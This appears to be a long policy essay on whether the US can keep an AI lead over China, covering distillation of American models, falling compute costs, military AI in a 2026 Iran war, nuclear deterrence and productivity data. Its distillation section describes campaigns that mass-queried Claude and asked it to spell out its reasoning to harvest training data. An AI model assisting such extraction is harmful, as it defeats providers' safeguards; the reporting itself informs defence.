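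The best American models are closed, so open weights mainly help Chinese laboratories keep up with each other. They also help Americans. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models. Qi Ruifeng adds that American companies have learned from Chinese work on efficiency, which weakens China's price advantage.

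Researchers who return to China from American laboratories know which approaches failed there, information that papers seldom report. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes returning staff, espionage, smuggled chips and distillation, and they think distillation deserves the most attention.

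### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model thousands of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach is appealing because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

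American companies have documented the practice on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks down the 16 million exchanges that the company announced in February, attributing more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

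*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, adds more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 that Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba. Qi Ruifeng reports that Anthropic disclosed an even larger campaign in September and has since made its models' reasoning harder to collect. These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories and supports export controls, although it says it matched much of the activity to particular firms through account data and internet addresses.

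### How much of China's progress does it explain?

Anthropic says that rapid Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. According to AsiaOne, a US official called large-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Kyle Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress.

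The available figures are inconclusive. DeepSeek has built some of China's best models, though it accounts for only about 0.3 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic has attributed to these four companies. However, it may have used other American models more, and a few thousand well-chosen answers can be more useful than a million carelessly chosen ones.

SCSP estimates that the US lead on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Chinese teams were still distilling American models while the lead grew, so distillation was not enough to hold it at 3 points. SCSP warns that such scores cannot distinguish copied progress from original work.

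A cut in access would give a better measure. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by seven months and improve at the same pace, and a quarter of Chinese progress comes from distillation. If distillation stopped and nothing replaced it, Chinese models would make only nine months' progress in the next year, and the lag would grow to ten months. If the share were half, the lag would reach 13 months. Both lags are within the past range of four to 14 months, so Beijing might need two years to distinguish even a large effect from ordinary variation.

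Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so a follower that relies on it can narrow a gap but will struggle to overtake the leader. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### Falling costs and an eleven-month delay

Even a follower that copies nothing directly benefits from falling costs. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's resources. It can afford what the leader did once the cost has fallen tenfold, which takes

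12 × log(10) / log(13) ≈ 10.8 months

The calculation assumes that the follower's costs fall as fast as everyone else's, that its budget stays the same, and that its target stays fixed. If the follower's budget doubled every year, the delay would shrink to eight and a half months.

It also assumes that the cost of developing a model falls as fast as the cost of using one, which Epoch AI measured. Development costs may fall more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls, and these range from threefold to tenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using a model at a given level falls five- to tenfold a year, of which better algorithms account for about threefold. Much of the rest comes from competition and cheaper chips, and export controls keep many of those chips from Chinese buyers.

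| Yearly fall in cost | Delay from a tenfold handicap |
|---|---|
| 13-fold | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 5-fold | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months |

The US would find it hard to keep any fixed level of AI capability to itself for more than a year or two. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were no more than about a year behind the frontier. A model good enough to plan an army's supplies does not become less useful when the other side gets a better one.

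However, the leader makes another eleven months of progress during the eleven months the follower needs to reach the leader's earlier level. With a constant tenfold handicap, the follower stays eleven months behind indefinitely, and if the handicap grew to a hundredfold, the delay would double. *The Price of Progress* also finds that the cost of running the newest models on tests rises between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as older abilities become cheap. Where an attacker and a defender compete directly, as in hacking, keeping up with the frontier matters more than reaching a fixed level of ability.

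### Many laboratories instead of one

The United States has three companies at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has no laboratory quite as good, but Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens that produce competitive models. They include a phone maker, a food-delivery company and an offshoot of a hedge fund. If one or two fail, others can take their place, and a breakthrough can come from a company that few people were watching.

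A US lead over China is harder to maintain than a lead over any single Chinese firm, because any one of several Chinese laboratories could match an American advance. If each of ten laboratories had an independent 10 percent chance of matching a particular advance within six months, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 65 percent.

But the laboratories' chances are not independent. Most of them need the same scarce chips, and several learn from the same American models, so one change by the US government or an American AI company can hurt them all at once. Spreading limited compute over ten companies also leaves each with less for its largest training run. Gul's best counterexample is Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which the company says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. If a few more models were trained that way, and also without the outputs of American models, the number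 of Chinese laboratories would be much stronger evidence that the American lead will not last.

### Telling a compounding lead from an eroding one

A lag that grows over several generations of models would be a strong sign that the American lead is compounding. If lags varied randomly, four Chinese flagship models in a row would show a steadily longer lag only once in 24 times, because four different numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, only one of which rises throughout. If a compounding lead would produce this pattern half the time, the pattern is 12 times as likely under a compounding lead as under random variation. An analyst who initially put the probability of a compounding lead at 20 percent should then raise it to 75 percent. The comparison has to use the same tests and the same point in each release cycle.

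Even if the time lag stayed the same, faster progress would widen the gap in ability, so Beijing would also need to watch the pace of American progress.

If a follower's gains stop when it loses access to American models, it has been relying more on those models than on its own inventions. Beijing may soon get some evidence on this, because Anthropic has tightened its defences since September and Washington restricted the overseas rental of American chips in November. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, outsiders will struggle to tell which of the two was responsible. Chinese officials can find out more by asking their laboratories how much training data came from American models and how well new models do without it. If Chinese models kept improving at the old pace, that would be good evidence against a compounding lead.

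The most direct sign of a working feedback loop would be an American laboratory whose research speeds up without more staff. Beijing can follow headcounts through company filings and professional networking sites, but the comparison is difficult because staff and computing power have been growing at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the supply of computing power grew about 3.3-fold. If a company is hiring and buying chips at that rate, the extra staff and chips could explain its faster progress. If models still improved more quickly each year after hiring levelled off, and chip purchases grew no faster than before, AI would be the most likely cause.

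Qi Ruifeng, writing for Chinese readers in December, thinks the balance may be shifting in America's favor because American companies are making their models harder to copy and increasingly using them to build the next ones. But he writes that there is not yet enough evidence of a structural gap in research speed, let alone a permanent American lead.

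## Military use of AI

A US lead in AI would shift power only once it reached the armed forces, even if it grew every year. Use in war is the best evidence that it has reached them. By the time an army fights with an AI system, engineers have connected it to the army's sensors, officers have learned when to trust it, and an enemy has tried to defeat it. But this evidence can come years after development begins. In 2026, US forces used targeting software against Iran that came from an American project begun in 2017.

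### Targeting software before the war

The Maven Smart System is the main American software for finding and choosing targets. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds it for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. AI models scan satellite pictures and drone video and mark possible targets. Maven shows these on one map with radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or missile units that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. People check the AI's labels and order the strike. Since late 2024 Maven has also included Anthropic's Claude, which answers questions in ordinary English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

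Beijing could follow much of the US military's use of AI in public documents. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using the AI system Maven matched the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 on the earlier team. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

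Contracts and user numbers show commitment better than performance, and suppliers tend to overstate them. Palantir claimed that Maven's users were doubling every six months, which CSIS estimated would mean about 80,000 in spring 2026. That May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who had no reason to understate the number, told Congress it was only "over 50 thousand" (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

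### What AI did in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the 38 days before a ceasefire. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the United States had never before carried out precision strikes at this rate.

Maven was central to the US campaign in Iran, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a November review by a US Air Force officer. Other systems worked inside Maven or alongside it.

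| System | Job | Claimed effect | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Combined sensor data, listed targets, matched weapons to them | Coordinating strikes took hours, not weeks | The Pentagon's AI chief |
| Claude, inside Maven | Sorted and ranked targets, searched reports | Targeting five times faster | One anonymous official |
| Unnamed warning software | Sent threat warnings to aircrews | 2–3 seconds, down from 20–30 minutes | Head of Air Force special operations |
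| Lattice, made by Anduril | Combined sensor data, supported autonomous systems | No figure | – |

American forces reportedly also used Claude, through another Palantir system, in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro two months before the war. CSIS gives no details of Claude's role in the raid.

Beijing can check the number of strikes against satellite images and Iranian reports, but not how much AI contributed to them. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and could only assume that Maven had played a central role. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported that Maven's users used about 20 billion tokens on one day of the war, but that the Pentagon would not give examples of what this produced. Twenty billion tokens is as much as 80,000 heavy users of a commercial chatbot might use in a day,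 and about 0.2 percent of what OpenAI could generate in that time.

Claims about speed are hard to interpret too. Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" and, a page later, "from weeks to hours". Both could be true if they refer to different steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike takes 30 hours: 24 to find and check the target, two to approve the attack and four to arm and fly the aircraft. If software cut the 24 hours to a few seconds, that step would be thousands of times faster, but the whole strike would be only about five times faster.

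Estimates of how much Maven increased the scale of attacks depend on the baseline. CSIS says the 1,000 targets on the first day were ten times what was possible before Maven. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* says the first day's attack was nearly double the size of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, which American forces planned without such software. The Iraq comparison deserves more weight because its baseline is an actual attack. The saving in staff may be a larger change than the increase in scale.

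The pace of strikes also fell. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* put the total at more than 5,500 by 11 March, or about 460 a day. The average for the rest of the campaign was about 290 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July the American commander had told Washington that his list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Faster software could not help much once few targets remained. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and keeping most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

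### The missiles that survived

Iran's mobile missile launchers are the part of the war most relevant to China, which also puts many of its missiles, including nuclear ones, on trucks. In May a US official said that Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). Iran had started with roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles, so its stock had fallen by about 750, but it had fired 500 of those itself in the first days of the war. Bombing therefore reduced Iran's stock by at most about 250 missiles, a tenth of the original total, net of those it repaired or finished building.

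The number of Iran's missile launchers that survived is uncertain. In early April, American intelligence estimated that about half had survived, but *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (Kogan, 2026) notes that this included launchers that bombs had buried but not destroyed. Either figure is a poor result for an air force that had weeks to search and faced weak defences. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (Secretary of Defense Rock, 2026), a pseudonymous military history essay, recounts that air forces had similar trouble finding German missiles in the Second World War and Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

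Still, the US military said that Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent after 11 days. Iran may have been saving missiles, but it also had launchers trapped underground. Trapping launchers can be decisive in a conventional war, since a launcher stuck in a tunnel for a week cannot support an invasion. It matters much less for nuclear deterrence, which needs only a few launchers to survive and fire later.

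### Drones, hacking and missile defence

Spending on autonomous weapons is easy for Beijing to see. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the office that develops them, up from $225.9 million (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). A 240-fold increase suggests that the Pentagon is serious, but Congress has to approve the money and factories have to build the weapons. DroneXL (2026) notes that the office's predecessor, Replicator, struggled to deliver drones on schedule and had repeated test failures. Beijing has less evidence from combat. A new American attack drone, LUCAS, debuted in Iran, but Stanley described a project to build semi-autonomous swarms as still in testing.

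Hacking is much harder to observe. A secret way into a network works only until the owner finds it, so a government has good reason not to use it in an exercise or a minor war. Beijing can learn from public AI models how quickly AI finds software flaws, but not which flaws American agencies are keeping in reserve. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that official fact sheets on the American weapons in the war mentioned "special capabilities we can't list here!"

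The United States is developing a national missile shield called Golden Dome, which relies on software to link sensors with interceptors. The first large tests checked that software and those links (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). The most ambitious part of the plan would put perhaps thousands of interceptors in orbit, but this constellation does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). China can track satellites, so it would see the constellation grow. It may already be preparing a response. Novelly reported in December that China had apparently fired a weapon from a satellite (*China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, 2026).

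### How Chinese officers read the war

Chinese military writers take AI targeting more seriously than they did three years ago. In November 2023 Israel said that an AI-assisted database had helped it strike more than 11,000 targets in Gaza. The Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted a military expert, Zhang Xuefeng, who thought the claim sounded like intelligence officers making excuses for their failure to foresee the Hamas attack. He added that using software to spot targets in images was nothing mysterious.

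On 3 March, an official PLA press account listed five lessons from the Iran war, none of them about AI. The list, reproduced by The Tribune, included the danger of internal enemies, the logic of superior firepower and the need for self-reliance. By April, PLA Daily was writing that AI warfare had reached a "turning point" because forces had used AI throughout a campaign for the first time, from intelligence to damage assessment. Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that the newspaper urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

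The fullest survey of Chinese military writing on the Iran war is Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), by Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer. Several of the writers he cites work at the Academy of Military Sciences. One of them, Kuang Lasheng, credits American success largely to years of spying, mapping and rehearsal that gave the AI good data, and warns that powerful algorithms achieve little with outdated information. The first day of the war had already shown this danger, when an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that American maps still showed the site as part of a military base. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake.

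Two other researchers at the academy, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, recommend attacking the networks that connect advanced weapons instead of matching those weapons one for one. Writers at the National Defense University also consider data centres useful targets, as does a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Iran had already fired drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley.

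Most of these writers conclude that AI matters, that the PLA's plans were right and that American systems have weak points. None of those Graham cites concludes that the United States is gaining a lead that China can never close. They have a professional interest in endorsing the PLA's existing plans, and Graham warns that their articles are not doctrine. Some of their evidence comes from the Pentagon. For instance, a paper from a centre at Fudan University relies on an American trade journal's report of a speech by Stanley.

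Other Chinese observers drew more confidence from the Iran war. *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, finds that Chinese analysts thought the war had exposed weaknesses in American forces and alliances. In *8 Takeaways from the US-Iran War*, an essay on a Tsinghua University site, Zhou argues that Iran lost nearly all its navy and air force but could still paralyse a fifth of the world's seaborne oil trade with cheap mines and missiles.

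American wars have changed Chinese policy before. According to Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, the 1991 Gulf War showed Beijing how obsolete its weapons were, and the 2003 Iraq war pushed the PLA towards the joint commands it created in 2015 and 2016. Both times, China responded to a frightening display of American technology with years of reform rather than an early war.

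### Would it work near Taiwan?

Maven performed well against a country that could do little to interfere with it. Even so, *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran hit American radars, satellite communications and important aircraft in five Gulf states. China has far more missiles and could do much greater damage to the sensors that supply Maven with data, as well as jam or cut their links to it. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI needs a connection to distant computers, and that the US Army's effort to build systems that work without one is at an early stage.

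A military that finds targets faster also uses up its missiles faster. Press TV's *The strategic arsenal US lost in war against Iran* (2026) claims that American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, 1,100 long-range air-launched missiles and 1,200 Patriot interceptors in 40 days. Press TV is Iranian state media and wants the losses to look crippling, but Chinese analysts have also stressed ammunition stocks. If the United States ran short of missiles in the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, it would be unable to hit some of the targets its better software found.

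The war is weak evidence about frontier models in particular. Chinese companies have long been good at Maven's core task, recognising objects in images. Much of the rest of Maven's capability came from data, practice and nine years of work on a single system. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States is ahead in using AI in war, but still not know whether a seven-month lead in language models gives it any military advantage.

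### Fearon on AI and nuclear weapons

The most serious possibility for Beijing is that AI will let the United States destroy China's nuclear forces or stop its missiles. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, whose theory of war underlies the case for preventive attack, argues that this is very unlikely.

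Until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could devastate the country, but a nuclear missile can destroy a city without a battlefield victory. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A much larger economy or a better army therefore no longer allows one state to conquer another that has a secure nuclear force. Fearon argues that this would remain true even if AI brought the United States enormous economic growth.

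AI could overcome China's nuclear deterrent only by making possible either a first strike that left China nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defence. A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale. Software could simulate the attack, but no one could know whether its estimate of the odds was accurate. China can also make the task harder cheaply, by using decoys or moving launchers at random. It could even put missile submarines in a large lake such as Qinghai, where no foreign navy can follow them.

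Arithmetic supports Fearon's point. If China has 100 mobile launchers and an American attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, it is only 37 percent. A 90 percent chance of destroying them all would require a 99.9 percent chance against each. In Iran, American and Israeli forces destroyed between a quarter and a half of the launchers in more than five weeks.

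Hacking is the most plausible way to disable many weapons at once, because an attacker could do so by exploiting a single flaw in a command network. But Fearon argues that a state can isolate these networks from the outside world and protect its radio messages with printed tables of random codes. The effect of hacking would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

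Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably and release decoys, and a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles by smuggling them in or sending them under the sea. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. The main exception he allows is AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons.

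Fearon treats the first strike and the defence separately, but the effects of partial success at both would multiply. If China had 500 warheads, a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them and a shield stopped 80 percent of the rest, ten would get through, which would still be a catastrophe for the United States. If the strike and the shield were equally effective, each would have to stop more than 95 percent of the warheads it faced to bring the expected number getting through below one. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes aims that fall well short of stopping a full Chinese attack, but even a limited shield can worry China because it might only have to stop the warheads that survived an American first strike.

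Fearon's argument offers China more reassurance about its survival than about its claim to Taiwan. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more. But he accepts that AI could help a country take or hold territory that is not vital to its nuclear-armed opponent. A Chinese leader could agree with Fearon about nuclear weapons and still fear losing the ability to take Taiwan.

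### Fear of an impossible strike

In the next chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Jim Mitre, Michael Horowitz and the volume's other editors infer from this that fear of a disarming strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike were a "technical fantasy". The KGB's power score is a precedent for this fear, although the Soviet Union did not launch a preventive attack.

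The Iran war also gives Beijing some reason to worry about American judgment. In May Trump said that Iran had perhaps 18 or 19 percent of its missiles left, while American intelligence put the figure at about 70 percent. New intelligence assessments suggested that he and his military advisers had overestimated what bombing would do to Iran's missile sites, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. Fearon expects leaders to be deterred from trying a first strike because they cannot test one beforehand, but this works only if they recognize the problem. Any president would presumably be more careful about attacking a nuclear power than about bombing Iran, but Chinese planners cannot be sure how an overconfident one would behave.

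Even a frightened government has less drastic options than war, such as building more launchers and decoys and keeping more submarines at sea. It would lack time for these measures only if the threat appeared suddenly, so hidden capabilities are the hardest part of the problem.

### Signs that would worry Beijing most

The United States would have every reason to hide a decisive capability until it used it. Suppose Beijing sees a 5 percent chance that American forces can secretly track all its missile submarines, and a 90 percent chance that they could keep such a capability secret for a year. A year without any sign of tracking should lower the first estimate only to about 4.5 percent. Secrecy also has a disadvantage for Washington, because its leaders cannot fully trust a system they have never tried against a real opponent.

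Beijing could test whether the United States can track its submarines. Crews could choose their patrol routes at random after leaving port, and the navy could record how often American ships, aircraft or underwater drones turned up nearby. If they appeared no more often than chance would predict, that would be only mildly reassuring, because a careful tracker would keep its distance. If aircraft repeatedly flew straight to a submarine on a random route, China would have strong evidence of tracking, because a leaked patrol plan could not explain it. Tracking submarines across the western Pacific would probably also require many sensors, and ships to place and maintain them, which China could look for.

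For mobile missiles, the Iran war provides a baseline. If American forces destroyed 90 percent of another country's launchers within a few days, Beijing would have to reconsider how safe its own are. It could also place decoys among its launchers and try to learn through espionage whether American analysts could tell them apart. In missile defence, the most worrying sign would be a test in which interceptors stopped a large salvo that included realistic decoys. In command networks, it would be finding American code inside a system China had thought was isolated. An unexplained failure would be much weaker evidence because, as Fearon notes, operators often cannot tell an attack from their own mistake.

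A decision about Taiwan might depend on a simpler indicator, the number of drones the United States can deploy around the island. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, wants to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of drones in the air, on the water and below it, according to a CNN analysis carried by KRDO. Each would cost far less than the ships and aircraft China would need for an invasion. Fearon also expects AI to favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. Beijing could track the growth of the drone force through contracts, exercises and deliveries to bases in the region. The drones would not need a frontier model or threaten China's nuclear weapons, but every delivery would make an invasion harder, so of all the military indicators this one would most strongly suggest that China's opportunity to invade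 was shrinking.

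## Growth and productivity statistics

A country with a larger economy can buy more ships, drones and missiles, and can keep replacing them for longer in a war. If AI added one percentage point a year to American growth, the economy would be about 10 percent larger after ten years than it would have been without that boost (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10). Spending the same share of output on defence would then buy about 10 percent more.

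That is a small change by the standards of preventive war. Suppose, crudely, that a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined military resources. If the United States and China start level, a 10 percent gain in US resources raises the US chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. In the earlier hypothetical example, China had reason to fight only if the shift exceeded 25 percentage points. By this rule, a shift of that size would require the United States to triple its resources relative to China's. Doing so in ten years would take nearly 12 extra percentage points of growth every year.

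Total output is also an imperfect guide to power. The political scientist Michael Beckley points out in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars even though China had a huge economy, because most of what China's people produced went on feeding them. He prefers to measure power by multiplying a country's output by its output per person.

Economic statistics are a late indicator of whether an invention is adding to a country's power. A company has to buy AI, learn to use it and reorganise its work before it produces more, and statisticians then need years of data to tell a lasting improvement from a temporary one.

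### The latest American figures

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a combined index of labour and capital, so it rises only when the economy gets more out of the same workers and equipment. The two fit together roughly as follows:

growth in output per hour ≈ contribution of extra capital + contribution of a more skilled workforce + TFP growth

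The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) attributes 0.9 points of that year's 2.2 percent labour productivity growth to capital intensity, 0.4 to labour composition and 0.8 to total factor productivity (TFP), with the small difference due to rounding. TFP had grown 1.5 percent in 2024. An AI boom that consisted only of buying more servers would raise the contribution from capital intensity, while better ways of working would raise TFP.

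In the most recent reading, output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), but above the 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

Growth in a single quarter can look more dramatic than growth over a full year. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, grew at a 4.3 percent annual rate, which is how much it would grow if it kept up that quarter's pace for a year. The rates for the previous three quarters were 0.2, 2.1 and 2.2 percent, so the economy grew only about 2.2 percent over the four quarters.

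Early estimates also change. The government first put third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4 percent and later revised it upward. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a productivity figure from before the revision. If all the extra output came from business and required no extra hours of work, productivity growth would rise to nearly 5 percent for the quarter and by about 0.3 points for the year. The bureau also revises estimates down. Quartz (2026) reported that it cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent.

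The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the United States had entered a lasting period of fast growth, like the late 1990s. The probability was 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity. A similar gap between the two measures opened in the mid-1990s, before the full gains from computers appeared. But a boom in equipment investment that never paid off would probably have produced the same gap.

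### Growth from building and growth from using

Much of America's recent growth comes from building and equipping data centres, which would raise GDP even if they were never used. Estimates of its contribution vary widely. The economist Jason Furman attributed about 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, called the effect of AI investment on growth that year "basically zero", according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*.

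Imports explain much of the disagreement over how much AI adds to US growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so a server that an American company buys from Taiwan adds to investment but subtracts the same amount from net exports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports calculations by Federal Reserve economists that AI-related spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, the net contribution was 0.73 points out of 2.1, or about a third. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, also estimates about a third for 2026. His estimate for the second quarter ranges from 36 to 50 percent, depending on which equipment he includes and whether he subtracts imports.

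Even these estimates leave out what companies would have built instead. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that home building fell in the third quarter as data centres crowded it out, while investment in computers grew at a 37.4 percent annual rate. AI also affects growth indirectly through share prices. Knightley estimates that households made richer by the AI stock boom spend an extra $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP.

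GDP measures domestic production, so it subtracts imports. An imported chip therefore adds nothing to GDP, even though it adds to the computing power that Washington could use. This makes the AI buildout easier for an analyst in Beijing to judge from chips and electricity than from GDP. GDP and productivity statistics could still show that companies are getting more done with AI, but so far they provide little evidence of this.

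In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compare productivity growth in industries that are highly exposed to AI, such as information, finance and professional services, with growth in less exposed ones, such as construction and transport. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries, but it was already doing so before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened since. Soto, Thieu and Allen conclude that the United States is still in a building phase.

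Faster growth would not necessarily come from AI. Continuum Economics reports that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested that the recent improvement might come from technology that businesses adopted during the pandemic. Companies' explanations for job cuts are also unreliable. Employers attributed 112,713 announced job cuts, 24 percent of the total, to AI, according to data Knightley cites from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm warns that naming AI can please investors.

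### Comparing with China

Chinese news services report the American figures almost immediately. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%* ("US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply up to 4.3%"; Niu Zhanlin, 2026), published the day after the revision, called AI investment the core engine of American growth. It also reported that trade had subtracted 3.21 points, since many of the chips and servers come from Asia.

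China's official growth is faster, but the measures differ. China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes output per worker, not per hour, so longer working hours would raise the figure. The table's TFP estimate comes from *China's Productivity Slowdown and Future Growth Potential* (2020), a World Bank paper by Loren Brandt and colleagues.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.2% (year to third quarter of 2026) | 5.0% (2025, official) |
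| Labour productivity growth | 3.0% per hour (2024) | 4.9% per worker (2024, official) |
| TFP growth per year | 0.6% (2007–19) | 0.7% (2009–18) |

China's faster growth in output per worker owes a lot to heavy investment and to methods that richer countries already use, so it is weak evidence about AI.

Economists have long doubted China's growth figures. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that local GDP numbers were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated growth in 2025 at 2.5 to 3 percent, about half the official rate. In *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019), John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel checked Chinese data against other countries' records of their exports to China. They found that Chinese statistics had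 become better at tracking booms and slumps, but that GDP had been suspiciously smooth since 2013.

An error of two points would be twice as large as the AI effect in the first example above. Chinese leaders may have better internal data than they publish, but it still comes largely from officials whose careers depend on growth. Beijing could therefore see more clearly whether AI is speeding up the American economy than whether it is speeding up China's.

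### Why the gains can take decades to appear

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth slowed after 1973 and stayed slow for about two decades while computers spread, according to Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*. It picked up strongly in the mid-1990s.

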